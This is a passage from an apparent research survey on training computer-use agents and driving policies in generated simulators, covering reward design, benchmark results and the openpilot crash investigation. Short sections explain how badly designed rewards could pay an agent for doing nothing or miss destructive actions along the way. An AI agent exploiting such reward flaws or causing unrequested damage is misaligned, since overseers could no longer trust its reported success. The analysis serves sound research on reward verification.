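*GUI-GENESIS* presents the last score as evidence that training in simulation works better than training in real applications. But the difference is only two tasks, which is well within noise because each score has a standard error of about four percentage points. Even the eight-task gain over the starting model could be luck, unless the trained model solved nearly all the tasks the starting model did, plus eight more. The one-task difference between the two rewards also doesn't show that rewards from code train a better agent than rewards from an AI judge.

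The savings are much clearer. All 1,118 generated apps, including those for testing, cost $302, or 27 cents each. The team estimates that one pass through a comparable training set on rented phones would cost over $28,000. Each interaction took 0.42 seconds instead of 4.81, but whole attempts, which include the agent's own computation, were only about twice as fast. About 17% of the apps still failed their automatic tests after five tries, and the team trained on them anyway.

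In *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared generated and real software on a larger benchmark. They generated 182 desktop programs in twelve categories, such as spreadsheets, mail and video players, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on trajectories from them. After fine-tuning, the model's Pass@3 on 244 OSWorld tasks, the share solved at least once in three attempts, rose from 41.39% to 56.97%.

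The same model scored 61.48% after training on an equal number of trajectories from OSWorld's own applications. Training in generated programs therefore produced over three-quarters of the gain from training in real ones. The gap was smaller when scores were averaged over single attempts, which are closer to what a user experiences, with 46.77% for generated programs and 48.06% for real ones. Training in generated programs fell furthest behind in spreadsheets and presentations but did better in the code editor. Training on both sources used twice as much data but reached only 58.61% on Pass@3.

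These programs are far more elaborate than the WeChat imitations. Jin and colleagues estimate that each costs $70.76 and takes four hours to produce, on average. Much of the work goes into repairs. An agent operates each program with mouse and keyboard and reports what fails. Two rounds of testing and repair raised the share of tests passed from 54.9% to 91.5%. In a comparison on 36 of the programs, a coding agent that received these reports raised the pass rate from 50.4% to 83.1%. When it had only the source code, the final pass rate was 48.8%.

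### Checking the reward before training

AI also writes the test for success, and can get it wrong. To illustrate its rewards, *GUI-GENESIS* uses the task "order a beef burger without onions", with

r = α · [burger in cart] + (1 − α) · [no onions in cart],

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. With α = 0.5, a burger with onions earns half the reward. An agent that does nothing earns half as well, because an empty cart contains no onions.

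Wang and colleagues designed their pipeline to catch this kind of error. One AI agent prepares the starting state and a correctly finished state. Another writes the reward from the task description and can't see the first agent's scripts, so the reward doesn't simply re-check how the finished state was made. The pipeline accepts the task only if the reward is exactly 0 in the starting state and exactly 1 in the finished state. Language models then review each task, and a strong agent tries to solve it.

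The result is 32,112 tasks in 110 environments: 94 generated web applications and 16 desktop applications. Reinforcement learning on about a third of the tasks, after a warm-up on examples from Anthropic's Claude, produced these scores:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 54.5% → 62.1% | 40.8% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 62.2% → 72.6% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

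The desktop training tasks include LibreOffice's spreadsheet program, which OSWorld-Verified also tests. WebArena's sites do not appear in training, so the smaller gains there are better evidence of transfer. These gains resemble Echoverse's modest gains on live sites, though WebArena consists of copies of websites. The largest training runs used only one random seed each.

In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the value of such checks by removing one at a time from their pipeline and fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on the resulting examples. With every check in place, the model averaged 35.3% on three outside benchmarks. The average fell to 31.1% without the check that the untouched starting state fails the task's test. Without the requirement that the coded verifier and two AI judges agree, it fell to 28.8%, slightly below the model's 29.5% before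 fine-tuning.

After reinforcement learning, their larger model, with 35 billion parameters, improved on all eight outside benchmarks. Its score on Online-Mind2Web rose from 69.60% to 80.77%, a much bigger live-web gain than Echoverse's. However, this agent could also type commands and call software tools directly, so the result doesn't show what practice on screens alone would achieve.

### Choosing between pictures and programs

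Test scores don't yet show which method trains better agents. Training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the Hunyuan team's generated screenshots raised its OSWorld score by 7.8 points, and training it on the CUA-Gym tasks raised its OSWorld-Verified score by 7.6 points. But before this training, the model scored 33.0% in one project and 54.5% in the other, so the similar gains are weak evidence about the training data.

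Whether generated pictures or a working program takes fewer resources depends on how often the agent will practise. A picture pipeline must generate an image at every new step, while a program takes more work to build but then needs little computation to run. Echoverse's reinforcement learning used 6,400 attempts of up to 50 turns each, or as many as 320,000 screens. At 57 seconds per picture, the speed of the phone-screen editor described earlier, generating that many screens one at a time would take about 211 days.

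Pictures can cover more software, because some software would be very hard to imitate as a working program. A picture may also be enough for learning where to click. Working programs are better for email, banking and other software where one action affects what other users see or what the agent can do next. But they still leave out some of what an agent would meet in real software. For example, the CUA-Gym web applications have no real login procedures, network delays or limits on how fast an agent may act.

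Checking a database also gives a more trustworthy reward than checking a picture, provided that the program and its verifier work. Generated programs and verifiers often don't at first. Most of these rewards are based on the required result and may miss damage done along the way. *CUA-GYM* acknowledges that its rewards don't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends in the same state. A team training an agent to handle real accounts would need to check for unwanted changes as well as the requested one.

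Teams could also combine the methods, first teaching an agent many interfaces by imitation on generated screenshots, then training it with reinforcement learning in working programs. None of these projects tested this.

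## Training a driving policy inside a learned video simulator

openpilot is driver-assistance software, and a human driver must supervise it at all times. It is a Level 2 system, which means that it can steer and control speed together, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Its developer, comma.ai, sells a $999 windscreen device that plugs into the electronics of many ordinary cars. The company has also described its training method in some detail, so it is possible to follow a policy from generated video to customers' cars.

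comma.ai began with plain imitation. Its founder George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), in *Imitation Learning*, recalls that an early copied policy drove for about ten seconds before its errors built up and it drifted to one side of the lane. The first version of openpilot therefore used a second network to correct the steering:

steering = f_steer(image) − α · f_lane(image),

where f_steer is the copied policy's output, f_lane is the average position of the two lane lines relative to the car, and α sets the strength of the correction. This made the system usable, but the lane network was hard to train. A simple sensor measures the steering angle, while "lane line" has no clear definition. To manage without lane lines, a policy has to learn how to recover from its own mistakes, and for that it needs a simulator.

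### Redrawing recorded video from a new position

comma.ai's older simulator takes a recorded drive and redraws it as if the car had been in a slightly different place. It starts with a depth map, which estimates how far away the surface behind each pixel is. Software uses the map to place every pixel at a point in three-dimensional space, moves the camera, and draws the points as they would look from there. If the policy steers 30 centimetres to the left of the human driver's path, the next image shows the street from 30 centimetres further left. comma.ai calls this reprojective simulation. As Goff and colleagues recount, the company used it to train the steering in openpilot 0.8.15 and the speed control in version 0.9.0.

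Other road users move exactly as they did in the recording, even if the policy swerves towards them. The simulator also has to fill in whatever the original camera couldn't see, such as the pavement behind a parked van. Errors in the depth map distort the picture, in addition to the lighting faults described earlier.

All these faults get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded one, so comma.ai typically keeps the two within 4 metres of each other. That is enough for steering within a lane, but it leaves very little room for differences in speed. If the human drove at 25 metres per second and the policy drives at 24, the simulated car is 4 metres behind after four seconds. Because the faults vary with the distance between the cars, a policy can also learn to use them as a clue to the right steering, which is a form of shortcut learning.

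### Generating the next frame

The learned simulator doesn't move recorded pixels around. It generates each new image from the preceding images and the car's movement.

A compressor first reduces each image to a short numerical code. In the 2025 system, comma.ai used a ready-made one from the image generator Stable Diffusion. It turned a colour picture of 128 × 256 pixels, or 98,304 numbers, into 2,048 numbers. The simulator predicts these codes because that takes much less computation than predicting pixels, and a decoder turns the results back into images.

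A diffusion transformer predicts the next code. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture in small steps, and a transformer is the type of network behind most language models. The main 2025 version had 500 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and comma.ai trained it on 400,000 one-minute clips at five frames a second. If o is the code of the true next frame and ε is random noise, training mixes the two:

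o_τ = τε + (1 − τ)o,

where τ, between 0 and 1, is the proportion of noise. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict o − ε, which is the direction from the noise to the frame. To generate a frame, the simulator starts from pure noise and takes 15 steps in the predicted directions. The new frame then joins the history, the oldest one drops out, and the process starts again.

The policy chooses a curvature and an acceleration, and a separate vehicle model calculates the car's resulting pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for orientation. The diffusion transformer uses this pose to generate the view. Because the vehicle model is separate, engineers can make the simulated car respond more slowly, or add wind, without retraining the video generator.

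A network trained only on clean recordings is not trained to continue from its own flawed frames. In 30% of training examples, Goff and colleagues therefore added noise to the past frames, labelled them as clean, and scored the network only on the newest frame. They found this essential for preventing errors from accumulating over a long rollout.

### Future anchoring

The policy has to learn the right action in each situation, and realistic video alone doesn't provide it. The recording contains only the action the human driver took from the human's own position. If the policy has drifted half a metre to the left on a straight road, copying the human's steering will keep it there.

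comma.ai solves this by giving the simulator part of the recording's future. Along with two seconds of past driving, the network receives one second of images and poses from a later point in the same drive. With x_t for the pose at step t and F for this future segment, the simulator draws the next image from

P(o_t | o_1, …, o_{t−1}, x_1, …, x_t, F).

An extra output of the same network predicts the path the car should take from its present position, giving five candidates of up to ten seconds each. Because F contains the place where the human driver ended up, a path that fits F has to lead back there. Running the vehicle model in reverse converts the path into a curvature and an acceleration, which the policy learns to copy as the correct action. The company calls this future anchoring.

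In one demonstration, Goff and colleagues forced the simulated car half a metre off course over the first 25 frames, or five seconds, and then let the model choose the path. If the future segment begins four seconds later and shows the car back in its original position, the planned path must move the car sideways by an average of 12.5 centimetres a second. A model without the future segment has no such target, and they report that its plans don't bring the car back from a bad position. When they repeated the test over 1,500 rollouts, the car in the generated video moved sideways slightly less than they had commanded.

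The policy never receives F, since a car on the road has no recording of its own future. It has to learn to infer from the last two seconds of video what the anchored model inferred with access to F.

The drawback of anchoring is that the simulated world tends towards the recorded outcome, whatever the policy does. In some of the team's examples, a traffic light turns green because the future frames show it green. If the policy brakes too late behind a slowing lorry, the future frames still show an undamaged car on an open road, and the simulation must lead to that scene. A learned simulator can in principle show other drivers reacting, which redrawn video can't, but an anchored one is probably poor at showing a policy what a crash looks like.

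### The training loop

The policy consists of two networks, and comma.ai trains only the second in the simulator. The first extracts features from the camera images and is trained on labelled tasks such as finding road edges and the car ahead. The second is a small transformer that takes two seconds of those features and outputs the curvature and acceleration.

Many copies of the policy drive in parallel. At each step of a rollout, the system stores the image, the action the policy took and the action the anchored model recommends. The rollout ends when it reaches the future segment. A central program then adjusts the policy to match the recommended actions and sends the new version to the copies. The procedure resembles DAgger, with the anchored model as an expert that can label millions of situations.

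The team also limits how much information passes from the first network to the second, which makes image faults harder to exploit. The later *openpilot 0.10.3* release notes describe a wider range of disturbances to the simulated car's motion.

### Low error on recordings, poor driving

In the earlier comparison of copying with on-policy training, Goff and colleagues also trained a third policy using the same loop in redrawn video. They ran the driving tests in MetaDrive, a hand-programmed simulator. In the lane-centre test, the car starts slightly out of place and has to settle where a human would drive. The team also measured how far each policy's predicted path was from the human's on 1,500 recorded clips not used in training.

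| | Copied recordings | Redrawn video | Generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-centre tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane changes completed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average error on recorded driving | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The copying policy had the lowest error on recorded driving but drove by far the worst, because small mistakes accumulate only when the policy controls the car (in a closed loop). At 25 metres per second, a car pointing 0.2 degrees to the left of the road's direction drifts about 9 centimetres sideways every second. Unless the policy corrects this, the car is half a metre off course in less than six seconds, and the recordings contain few examples of such corrections.

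A team that chose the policy with the lowest error on recordings would have released the wrong one. Of the other two, the policy trained in generated video had 7% more error than the one trained in redrawn video, but they drove almost equally well. Error on recordings therefore can't replace a closed-loop test, though three policies are too few to show that it is always useless.

The results also provide no evidence that generated video trains a better steering policy than redrawn video. Both policies learned from the same kind of anchored plans, so the large improvement over copying probably comes from practising with a teacher that can demonstrate recovery. The tests involved small starting errors, which redrawn video handles well. There were also few tests. A policy that failed one in ten would still have about an 8% chance of passing 24 independent ones.

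### The trial with 500 users

comma.ai then tried both simulator-trained policies on the road, with a group of 500 openpilot users over about two months. The policies controlled only the steering. A conventional adaptive cruise control, using radar and a detector for the car ahead, controlled the speed.

| | Redrawn video | Generated video |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 47,047 | 40,026 |
| Share of driving time engaged | 27.63% | 29.92% |
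| Share of distance engaged | 48.10% | 52.49% |

The policy trained in generated video was steering for just over half of the distance its users drove. This is good evidence that its skills transferred to real roads, since drivers can switch it off at any time. The gap of about four percentage points between the policies is harder to interpret because Goff and colleagues don't report how they assigned drivers or trips to each one, so different routes could explain it. The figures also imply that cars travelled roughly two and a half times as fast with the system on as with it off, which suggests that drivers used it mostly on faster roads and steered themselves on more complicated streets.

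Engagement measures how willing people are to leave the system on. It doesn't count near misses or the times when a driver took over just before a collision. A policy that steers smoothly but fails to detect one stopped car in a thousand might have excellent engagement until it crashes, and might even score higher than a more cautious system that annoys its users by braking unnecessarily. High engagement can also create a risk, because a driver who has not had to intervene for an hour may stop paying attention. Serious crashes are rare enough that 500 people could easily drive for two months without one, even if the system were considerably more dangerous than an unassisted driver.

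### From partly to fully generated practice

The standard version of openpilot adopted the method in two stages. In *openpilot 0.10* (2025), the anchored model replaced a hand-tuned planner as the source of recommended actions, but the images were still redrawn recordings. The planner had worked out how to get from the car's current position to where a human would be. To prepare for generated images, comma.ai also passed the redrawn ones through its compressor and back during training, and found that the loss of detail did not significantly harm the policy.

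Version 0.11, released on 17 March 2026 according to kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot*, also used generated images. According to comma.ai's release notes, *openpilot 0.11* (2026), the simulator has two billion parameters, four times as many as the main 2025 version. The company trained it on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, or almost five years. A new compressor encodes the wide and narrow camera views together and keeps four times as many numbers per image as the old one. The simulator generates 12.2 frames a second on each graphics processor, so a seven-second rollout takes about three seconds.

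The main improvement was in speed control. Since redrawn video couldn't show a car moving much faster or slower than the recorded one, the earlier policies got little training in reaching a sensible speed and didn't do it reliably on motorways. comma.ai tested the new policy by starting it on an empty simulated motorway at various speeds, including from a standstill. It reports that the policy is "much more confident" in settling on an appropriate speed, but gives no pass rate.

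The other evidence is comma.ai's report that users of its nightly test version now prefer openpilot's Experimental mode to the conventional cruise control. In this mode, introduced in *openpilot 0.9.0*, the policy chooses the speed, slows down for turns and stops at traffic lights. People who install nightly test software in their cars probably tolerate odd behaviour more than the average driver does, and their preference is no better a measure of safety than engagement was in the earlier trial.

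comma.ai describes the new policy as the first robotics agent "fully trained in a learned simulation" to reach real users. The description fits the part that chooses actions. The network that extracts features from the images still learns separately, from labelled outputs such as lane lines and the car ahead, and openpilot keeps its detector for the car ahead as a fallback. Version 0.11.2 followed in October 2026.

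### Crashes into stopped vehicles

On 21 September 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary investigation into openpilot and about 30,000 of the devices that run it. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the cars hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. The crashes killed three people and injured eleven others. So far, NHTSA thinks openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

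One of the two fatal crashes appears to have happened in Louisiana in February 2026. A Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, and two rear passengers in the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026).

The investigation has not established that openpilot caused any of these crashes, let alone that training in generated video did. NHTSA has confirmed only that the system was "on or engaged" in several of them, and a device can be on without controlling the car. In some car models, openpilot only keeps the car in its lane while the manufacturer's cruise control does the braking, as 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) explains. The Louisiana crash happened before the general release of version 0.11.

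Still, the crashes involve stopped vehicles, a hazard that the published steering tests leave out. Stopped vehicles have long been difficult for driver-assistance systems, and comma.ai's website warns that they may affect openpilot's cruise control. The company had worked on the problem before the investigation. Until version 0.10, it ignored 78% of low-speed frames when training its detector for the car ahead. It reduced this to 52% and tested the new detector in 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car. The change improved detection, but the policy also has to brake in time. Ordinary recordings contain few near misses with stopped cars, and a simulator anchored to the uneventful end of each drive gives a policy little chance to practise them.

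## Training driving policies on generated dangerous traffic

Recordings contain few near misses because drivers avoid danger, and nobody can responsibly stage crashes on public roads to collect more. Recording more ordinary driving doesn't solve the problem. *World Engine* (2026), by researchers working with the Chinese company Huawei, trained the same policy on between 12,000 and 103,000 recorded scenes. The policy's score rose steadily with more data on common scenes but levelled off on dangerous ones.

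Several teams generate dangerous traffic in simulation, where a driving policy can meet the same reckless driver a thousand times. Most teams measure the improvement in the same simulator they used for training, so it is hard to show that this practice makes the policy safer on a real road.

### How engineers make rare events

One method is to edit a reconstructed scene. The software represents each vehicle as a separate object, so engineers can remove a van, move it to another lane or send it along a new path.

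Another method controls how other road users behave. A traffic model generates a path for every nearby vehicle, and engineers give one vehicle a destination that conflicts with the policy's route. The method determines only how vehicles move, so a renderer or video model has to produce the images.

Engineers can also generate dangerous events with a video model. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese electronics and car company, describes a collection that started with 10,000 ordinary driving clips. The team wrote prompts by combining these clips with randomly chosen weather, hazards and driver responses. They checked that each prompt was physically plausible, including its reaction times and braking distances, and people reviewed the resulting videos. The team also used game engines and the CARLA simulator to produce more collisions and aggressive manoeuvres, sometimes by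 adding a badly driven car next to the main one.

Together with clips of real crashes from public sources, this produced about 78,000 samples, or 0.6% of the training data. Xiaomi used them to train its learned simulator, to give it examples of crashes. It then trained the driving policy in that simulator.

### One training loop from start to finish

World Engine combines reconstruction with controlled traffic. It starts with a policy trained by imitation on about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of real drives. The policy takes images from eight cameras, scores a fixed list of candidate trajectories and follows the highest-scoring one.

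The team first looks for scenes that this policy can't handle. A simple simulator, which represents vehicles as boxes and the road as a map, runs the policy's chosen path against the recorded traffic. If the path hits something or leaves the road, the team adds the scene to its list. This produced 5,340 scenes, or about one in ten. With a rate that high, many were probably ordinary situations that a fairly weak policy handled badly. The share was much smaller for Huawei's stronger policy.

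Next, the team rebuilds each scene with 3D Gaussian splatting and varies the traffic. In a variation called an intent attack, the software picks one of the road users nearest to the policy's car, for example one of the closest three, and gives it a new destination within a metre or two of where the policy's car was heading. A diffusion model then generates paths for all the road users, so a van in the next lane might now cut in. The software discards scenes that begin with an unavoidable collision or put a vehicle off the road.

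The policy then drives. It chooses a trajectory, a controller converts this into steering and acceleration, and the renderer draws what the cameras would see from the new position, with the van in its new place. At each step the policy earns the reward

r = r_collision × r_road × (5 r_progress + 5 r_time + 2 r_comfort) / 12.

The first two terms work as gates. r_collision is 0 if the policy causes a collision with a moving road user, 0.5 if it hits a single stationary object and 1 otherwise. r_road is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. Progress ranges from 0 to 1. r_time is 1 if a collision is more than a second away at current speeds, and r_comfort is 1 if the car avoids harsh movements. The values below are invented to show how the formula scores different responses to the van.

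| Response | Progress | Time margin | Comfort | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off early | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Brake hard | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Keep going and narrowly miss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Stop and wait | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Run into the van | any | any | any | 0 |

The team found that giving progress and time margin equal weight helped prevent policies that never move and policies that rush through gaps. With this weighting, a narrow miss at full progress scores the same as standing still.

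Finally, training changes the policy to maximise

E[R − λ Σ_t KL(π(·|o_t) ‖ π_ref(·|o_t))],

where R is the total reward over a run, with later rewards counting for less, and π_ref is the policy before this stage. KL measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ, and λ sets the penalty for moving away. The penalty, together with ordinary recordings mixed into the data, keeps the policy from forgetting how to drive normally. From the simulated runs, the team kept 31,508 frames, favouring failures and near failures. Training on them took 11 hours. Repeating the whole process for several rounds tended to make this small policy unstable.

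### World Engine's results in simulation

The team tested the policy on 288 difficult scenes from a separate part of nuPlan, rebuilt in the same simulator. Each lasted four seconds. The other cars followed a simple rule that adjusted their speed to the gap ahead.

| Further training | Scenes without a crash or leaving the road | Progress | Overall driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
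| Recordings of common scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Interactive practice, no generated traffic | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full World Engine | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The full method cut failures from about 76 to 32. The team chose scenes where baseline policies tend to fail, so almost any change to the policy might have helped a little. But further training on recordings did not raise the success rate, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the practice itself.

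Some of the extra safety came from more cautious driving. The policy trained on synthetic replays avoided nearly as many crashes as the full method but made about a third less progress. Adding generated traffic to interactive practice reduced progress less, by 9 points, and raised the success rate by 11. The final policy still made slightly more progress than the original.

After this training, the policy outperformed one trained on more than twice as many recorded scenes. The team estimates that matching its closed-loop gains with recordings alone would take about ten times as much data, but they extrapolated the measured trend well beyond their largest dataset to get that figure.

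### Huawei's version and the test in Shanghai

Huawei then applied the method to its driver-assistance system, which runs in more than a million vehicles. The starting policy had learned from 80,000 hours of driving. Huawei trained it further on a mix of one million generated clips and five million ordinary ones.

Huawei's quality-assurance simulator runs the policy on the car's own computer. In 643 rare scenarios where another vehicle cuts in, collisions with that vehicle fell by 45.5%. In 1,206 other rare scenarios, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8% and collisions at intersections by 24.1%. Collisions with moving road users also fell by 13.2% in nearly 11,000 common scenarios, so the policy did not get worse at everyday driving. *World Engine* reports only percentages for these tests, so a fall of 45.5% could mean 6 collisions instead of 11 or 60 instead of 110.

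The team also drove about 200 km in Shanghai with each version of the policy. The new version needed no interventions, and the old one needed one after it failed to respond to a car merging into its lane and tried to accelerate. This shows that a policy trained partly on generated dangerous traffic can work in real traffic, but it provides almost no evidence that the training made the policy safer. If both versions needed an intervention every 200 km on average, the new one would still have about a 37% chance of finishing without any.

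### Comparing RAD-2 and Xiaomi's system

*RAD-2* finds dangerous situations in recordings instead of generating new traffic. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, had a trained planner drive through 50,000 recorded clips, choosing at random among its own candidate trajectories. They kept clips where this created a high risk of collision or led to slow driving.

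Their simulator doesn't generate images either. Many driving networks convert camera images into a map of numerical features seen from above, and this simulator shifts and rotates that map as the car leaves its recorded path. A generator network proposes 32 trajectories, and a discriminator network scores them. Reinforcement learning compares four runs from the same starting point and trains the discriminator to give higher scores to the choices that led to better results. The safety reward depends on the most dangerous moment of a run, so a long safe stretch doesn't offset a near miss.

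On 512 difficult clips not used in training, the collision rate fell from 53.3% to 23.4%. Improving only the generator again traded progress for safety. Gao and colleagues taught it to slow down near danger and speed up when it lagged, which reduced the collision rate to 28.7% but also reduced the share of test clips in which the car covered the full expected distance, from 51.6% to 39.1%. Training both networks, with some extra imitation, raised that share to 73.6%.

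Xiaomi's policy practises in generated video. The simulator receives the planned trajectory, moves the car and draws the next images. Training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The reward adds terms for progress, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort, and subtracts penalties for crashing or leaving the road. Because the terms are added, enough progress could offset a collision if the weights allowed it. World Engine rules this out by multiplying its reward terms instead of adding them.

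Xiaomi's policy crashed 4 times in 1,000 test scenes, while the best policy trained without the simulator crashed 12 times and made almost the same progress. Because both counts are small, the threefold reduction is a rough estimate.

| System | Main result | Where the team measured it | Road evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *World Engine*, research version | Success rate from 73.7% to 88.9% | Training simulator, new scenes | None |
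| *World Engine*, Huawei version | 45.5% fewer cut-in collisions | Huawei's quality-assurance simulator | No interventions in about 200 km, against one before |
| RAD-2, from Gao and colleagues | Collision rate from 53.3% to 23.4% | Training simulator, new clips | Better perceived safety and smoothness, without figures |
| *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* | Collision rate from 1.2% to 0.4% | Training simulator, new scenes | None for this policy |

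Gao and colleagues also tested RAD-2 in a simulator with photorealistic reconstructed scenes, where its collision rate was 25.0%, compared with 28.1% for their earlier system. However, they had trained the discriminator on other clips in that simulator, so this wasn't a clean test of transfer.

Xiaomi's simulator ranked six versions of the company's driving policy in the same order as real-vehicle tests did for dangerous lane changes and late braking. This suggests that the simulator can help choose between policies, but it doesn't show that training policies in it reduces crashes on the road.

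### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, announced a simulator for events that its cars rarely or never encounter. The company built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so the simulator can draw on much more than Waymo's own drives. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data (distance measurements made with laser pulses) as well as camera images.

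Engineers can control the simulator in three ways. Driving inputs let them simulate what would have happened if the car had acted differently, such as going ahead instead of giving way. Layout controls let them move other road users and change roads or traffic lights. Text prompts let them change the weather or time of day, or create an entire scene. The simulator can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

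Waymo has shown clips of scenes as varied as a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a car driving the wrong way and an elephant on the road. But the company has not published measurements of how realistically the objects move, how well the camera and lidar data agree, or how accurately the simulator follows driving inputs. It also has not published a comparison of its driving system with and without practice in the simulator. Waymo says its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but this record doesn't show how much the new simulator contributes.

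NVIDIA's OmniDreams is a similar generator for closed-loop simulation. According to a comparison in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, it can produce minutes of video for up to seven cameras in real time, and engineers control it through the scene's layout.

### Learning to drive without generated images

Training driving policies in simulation with camera images is slow. On eight powerful processors, World Engine's test platform took about 25 minutes to simulate 38 minutes of driving. Rendering the images took about 15% of the time for each step, and running the camera policy took most of the rest.

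*DriveZero* (2026), from another team at Xiaomi, avoids both drawbacks. Its driving component, DriveRL, receives structured data: the positions and speeds of up to 96 road users, a map, the traffic lights and two points to aim for. It starts with random behaviour and learns by PPO, without copying human driving. Recordings supply only the starting scenes, the surrounding traffic and the goals, though in training the goals are places the human driver later reached.

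DriveRL trained in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 processors. Each of its 2,400 updates used 110 steps per world, at five steps per simulated second, for a total of roughly 330 years of driving in 21 hours. With that much practice, the policy can encounter many dangerous situations through its own mistakes.

In the standard version, the other vehicles follow simple rules or their recorded paths. The team can also use self-play, where copies of the policy drive some of the other cars and respond to one another. Self-play helped little on the nuPlan benchmark, which the team attributes to the benchmark's rule-driven traffic. The team used self-play for the version that drove on real roads.

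That version ran on a small fleet, using the cars' own object detection and mapping. Xiaomi has released a video of it driving in dense city traffic, but not the distance driven or the number of interventions. The road test therefore shows that a policy can drive a real car without having learned from human demonstrations or generated images, but not how safely it drives.

DriveZero itself, the camera-only planner, was not the system on the road. It learned from recorded images to reproduce the trajectories that DriveRL would choose. In a test of four-second plans, it scored 94.8 points, the same as the human drivers. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes to its training raised the score to 95.3, the best result.

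The better approach depends on the danger. Structured data are enough for learning when to brake for a car that cuts in, and they allow far more practice. But they leave out anything that the detector misses or has no category for, such as floodwater or a sofa in the road. Practice like DriveRL's might have helped openpilot avoid its crashes into stopped vehicles if it detected the vehicles but braked too late, but not if it failed to detect them.

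### Where generated traffic breaks down

In generated video, objects can change shape or vanish. If a child walks behind a parked van and never reappears, a driving policy would learn that hidden pedestrians are harmless. The Xiaomi simulator team tested whether their model could track a named object by having it outline the object in successive frames. The overlap with the correct outline fell from 67% in the reference frame to 55% ten frames later and 17% after thirty. This shows that the model quickly loses track of objects, though it doesn't directly measure how often they vanish. To limit such errors, the simulator also receives images from a 3D reconstruction of the recorded scene, but these can't stabilise objects that were added by a prompt.

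Simulated drivers may not react to the policy, or may give way too readily. In RAD-2, other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the policy brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. The policy could then learn that braking is dangerous. Traffic that always adjusts to the gap ahead can instead teach the policy to push in, because someone always makes room. World Engine's traffic model can produce more varied responses, but its team says that it is less faithful for pedestrians and cyclists. In DriveRL's nuPlan training, pedestrians followed their recorded paths.

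Replayed vehicles that enter partway through a recording can also appear in impossible places, such as on top of the policy's car if it has taken a different path from the recorded one. DriveRL therefore adds these vehicles only if the policy's car is within 5 metres of its recorded position and facing almost the same way as in the recording.

Evasive manoeuvres are especially difficult to simulate in reconstructed scenes, because a hard swerve takes the car off the recorded route just when a reliable image matters most. Waymo says its fully generated scenes degrade less on new routes, but has published no measurements to support this.

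World Engine and Xiaomi's simulator both detect crashes by checking whether the outlines of two objects overlap, so they can penalise a crash without drawing it correctly. But the physics just before a crash also matters, and it can be crude. World Engine and DriveRL use a simple vehicle model in which the tyres never slide, so a policy could learn to escape with a swerve that would make a real car skid on a wet road.

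World Engine can also find only the kinds of failure that already occur in its recordings. Waymo's simulator can generate events that were never recorded, but an engineer still has to think of them, and Waymo may have no real drive to check the result against.

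## Carrying skills from games and generated 3D worlds to desktops and cars

The policies described so far were trained on imitations of their eventual task. Other teams train a policy on one kind of task and then move it to another, because games are safe to practise in and the internet has millions of hours of recordings of people using computers.

A policy trained in a game may learn skills that could be useful elsewhere, such as recognising a door from an odd angle, keeping a target in the middle of the view, trying another route when one is blocked, and connecting the words "red house" with a red house. Other knowledge applies only where the policy learned it. For example, the keyboard key that opens a chest in a game may type a letter in a spreadsheet. A policy also can't learn from a game how far a particular car travels before it stops on a wet road.

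Persistence seems to be one habit that carries over. In *InfiniteWeb* (2026), an agent trained on generated websites also improved at desktop software. One task asked it to switch a code editor's language to Arabic. Before training, the agent paged through the list of languages, didn't see Arabic and gave up after five steps. After training, it typed the name, scrolled, cleared the box and tried again until it found the option. The team picked cases where the original agent failed in every run and the trained one always succeeded, so these examples don't show how often such habits carry over.

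Training on one task can also make a policy worse at another. *OpenVisTool* (2026) fine-tuned the same nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on one kind of visual task at a time. Training on screens alone raised its visual-search score by 14.1 points, but training on visual search alone cut its score on Web2HTML, a web-page task, from 42.0 to 21.6. Training on all five kinds together produced the best average score.

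### One keyboard and mouse for every task

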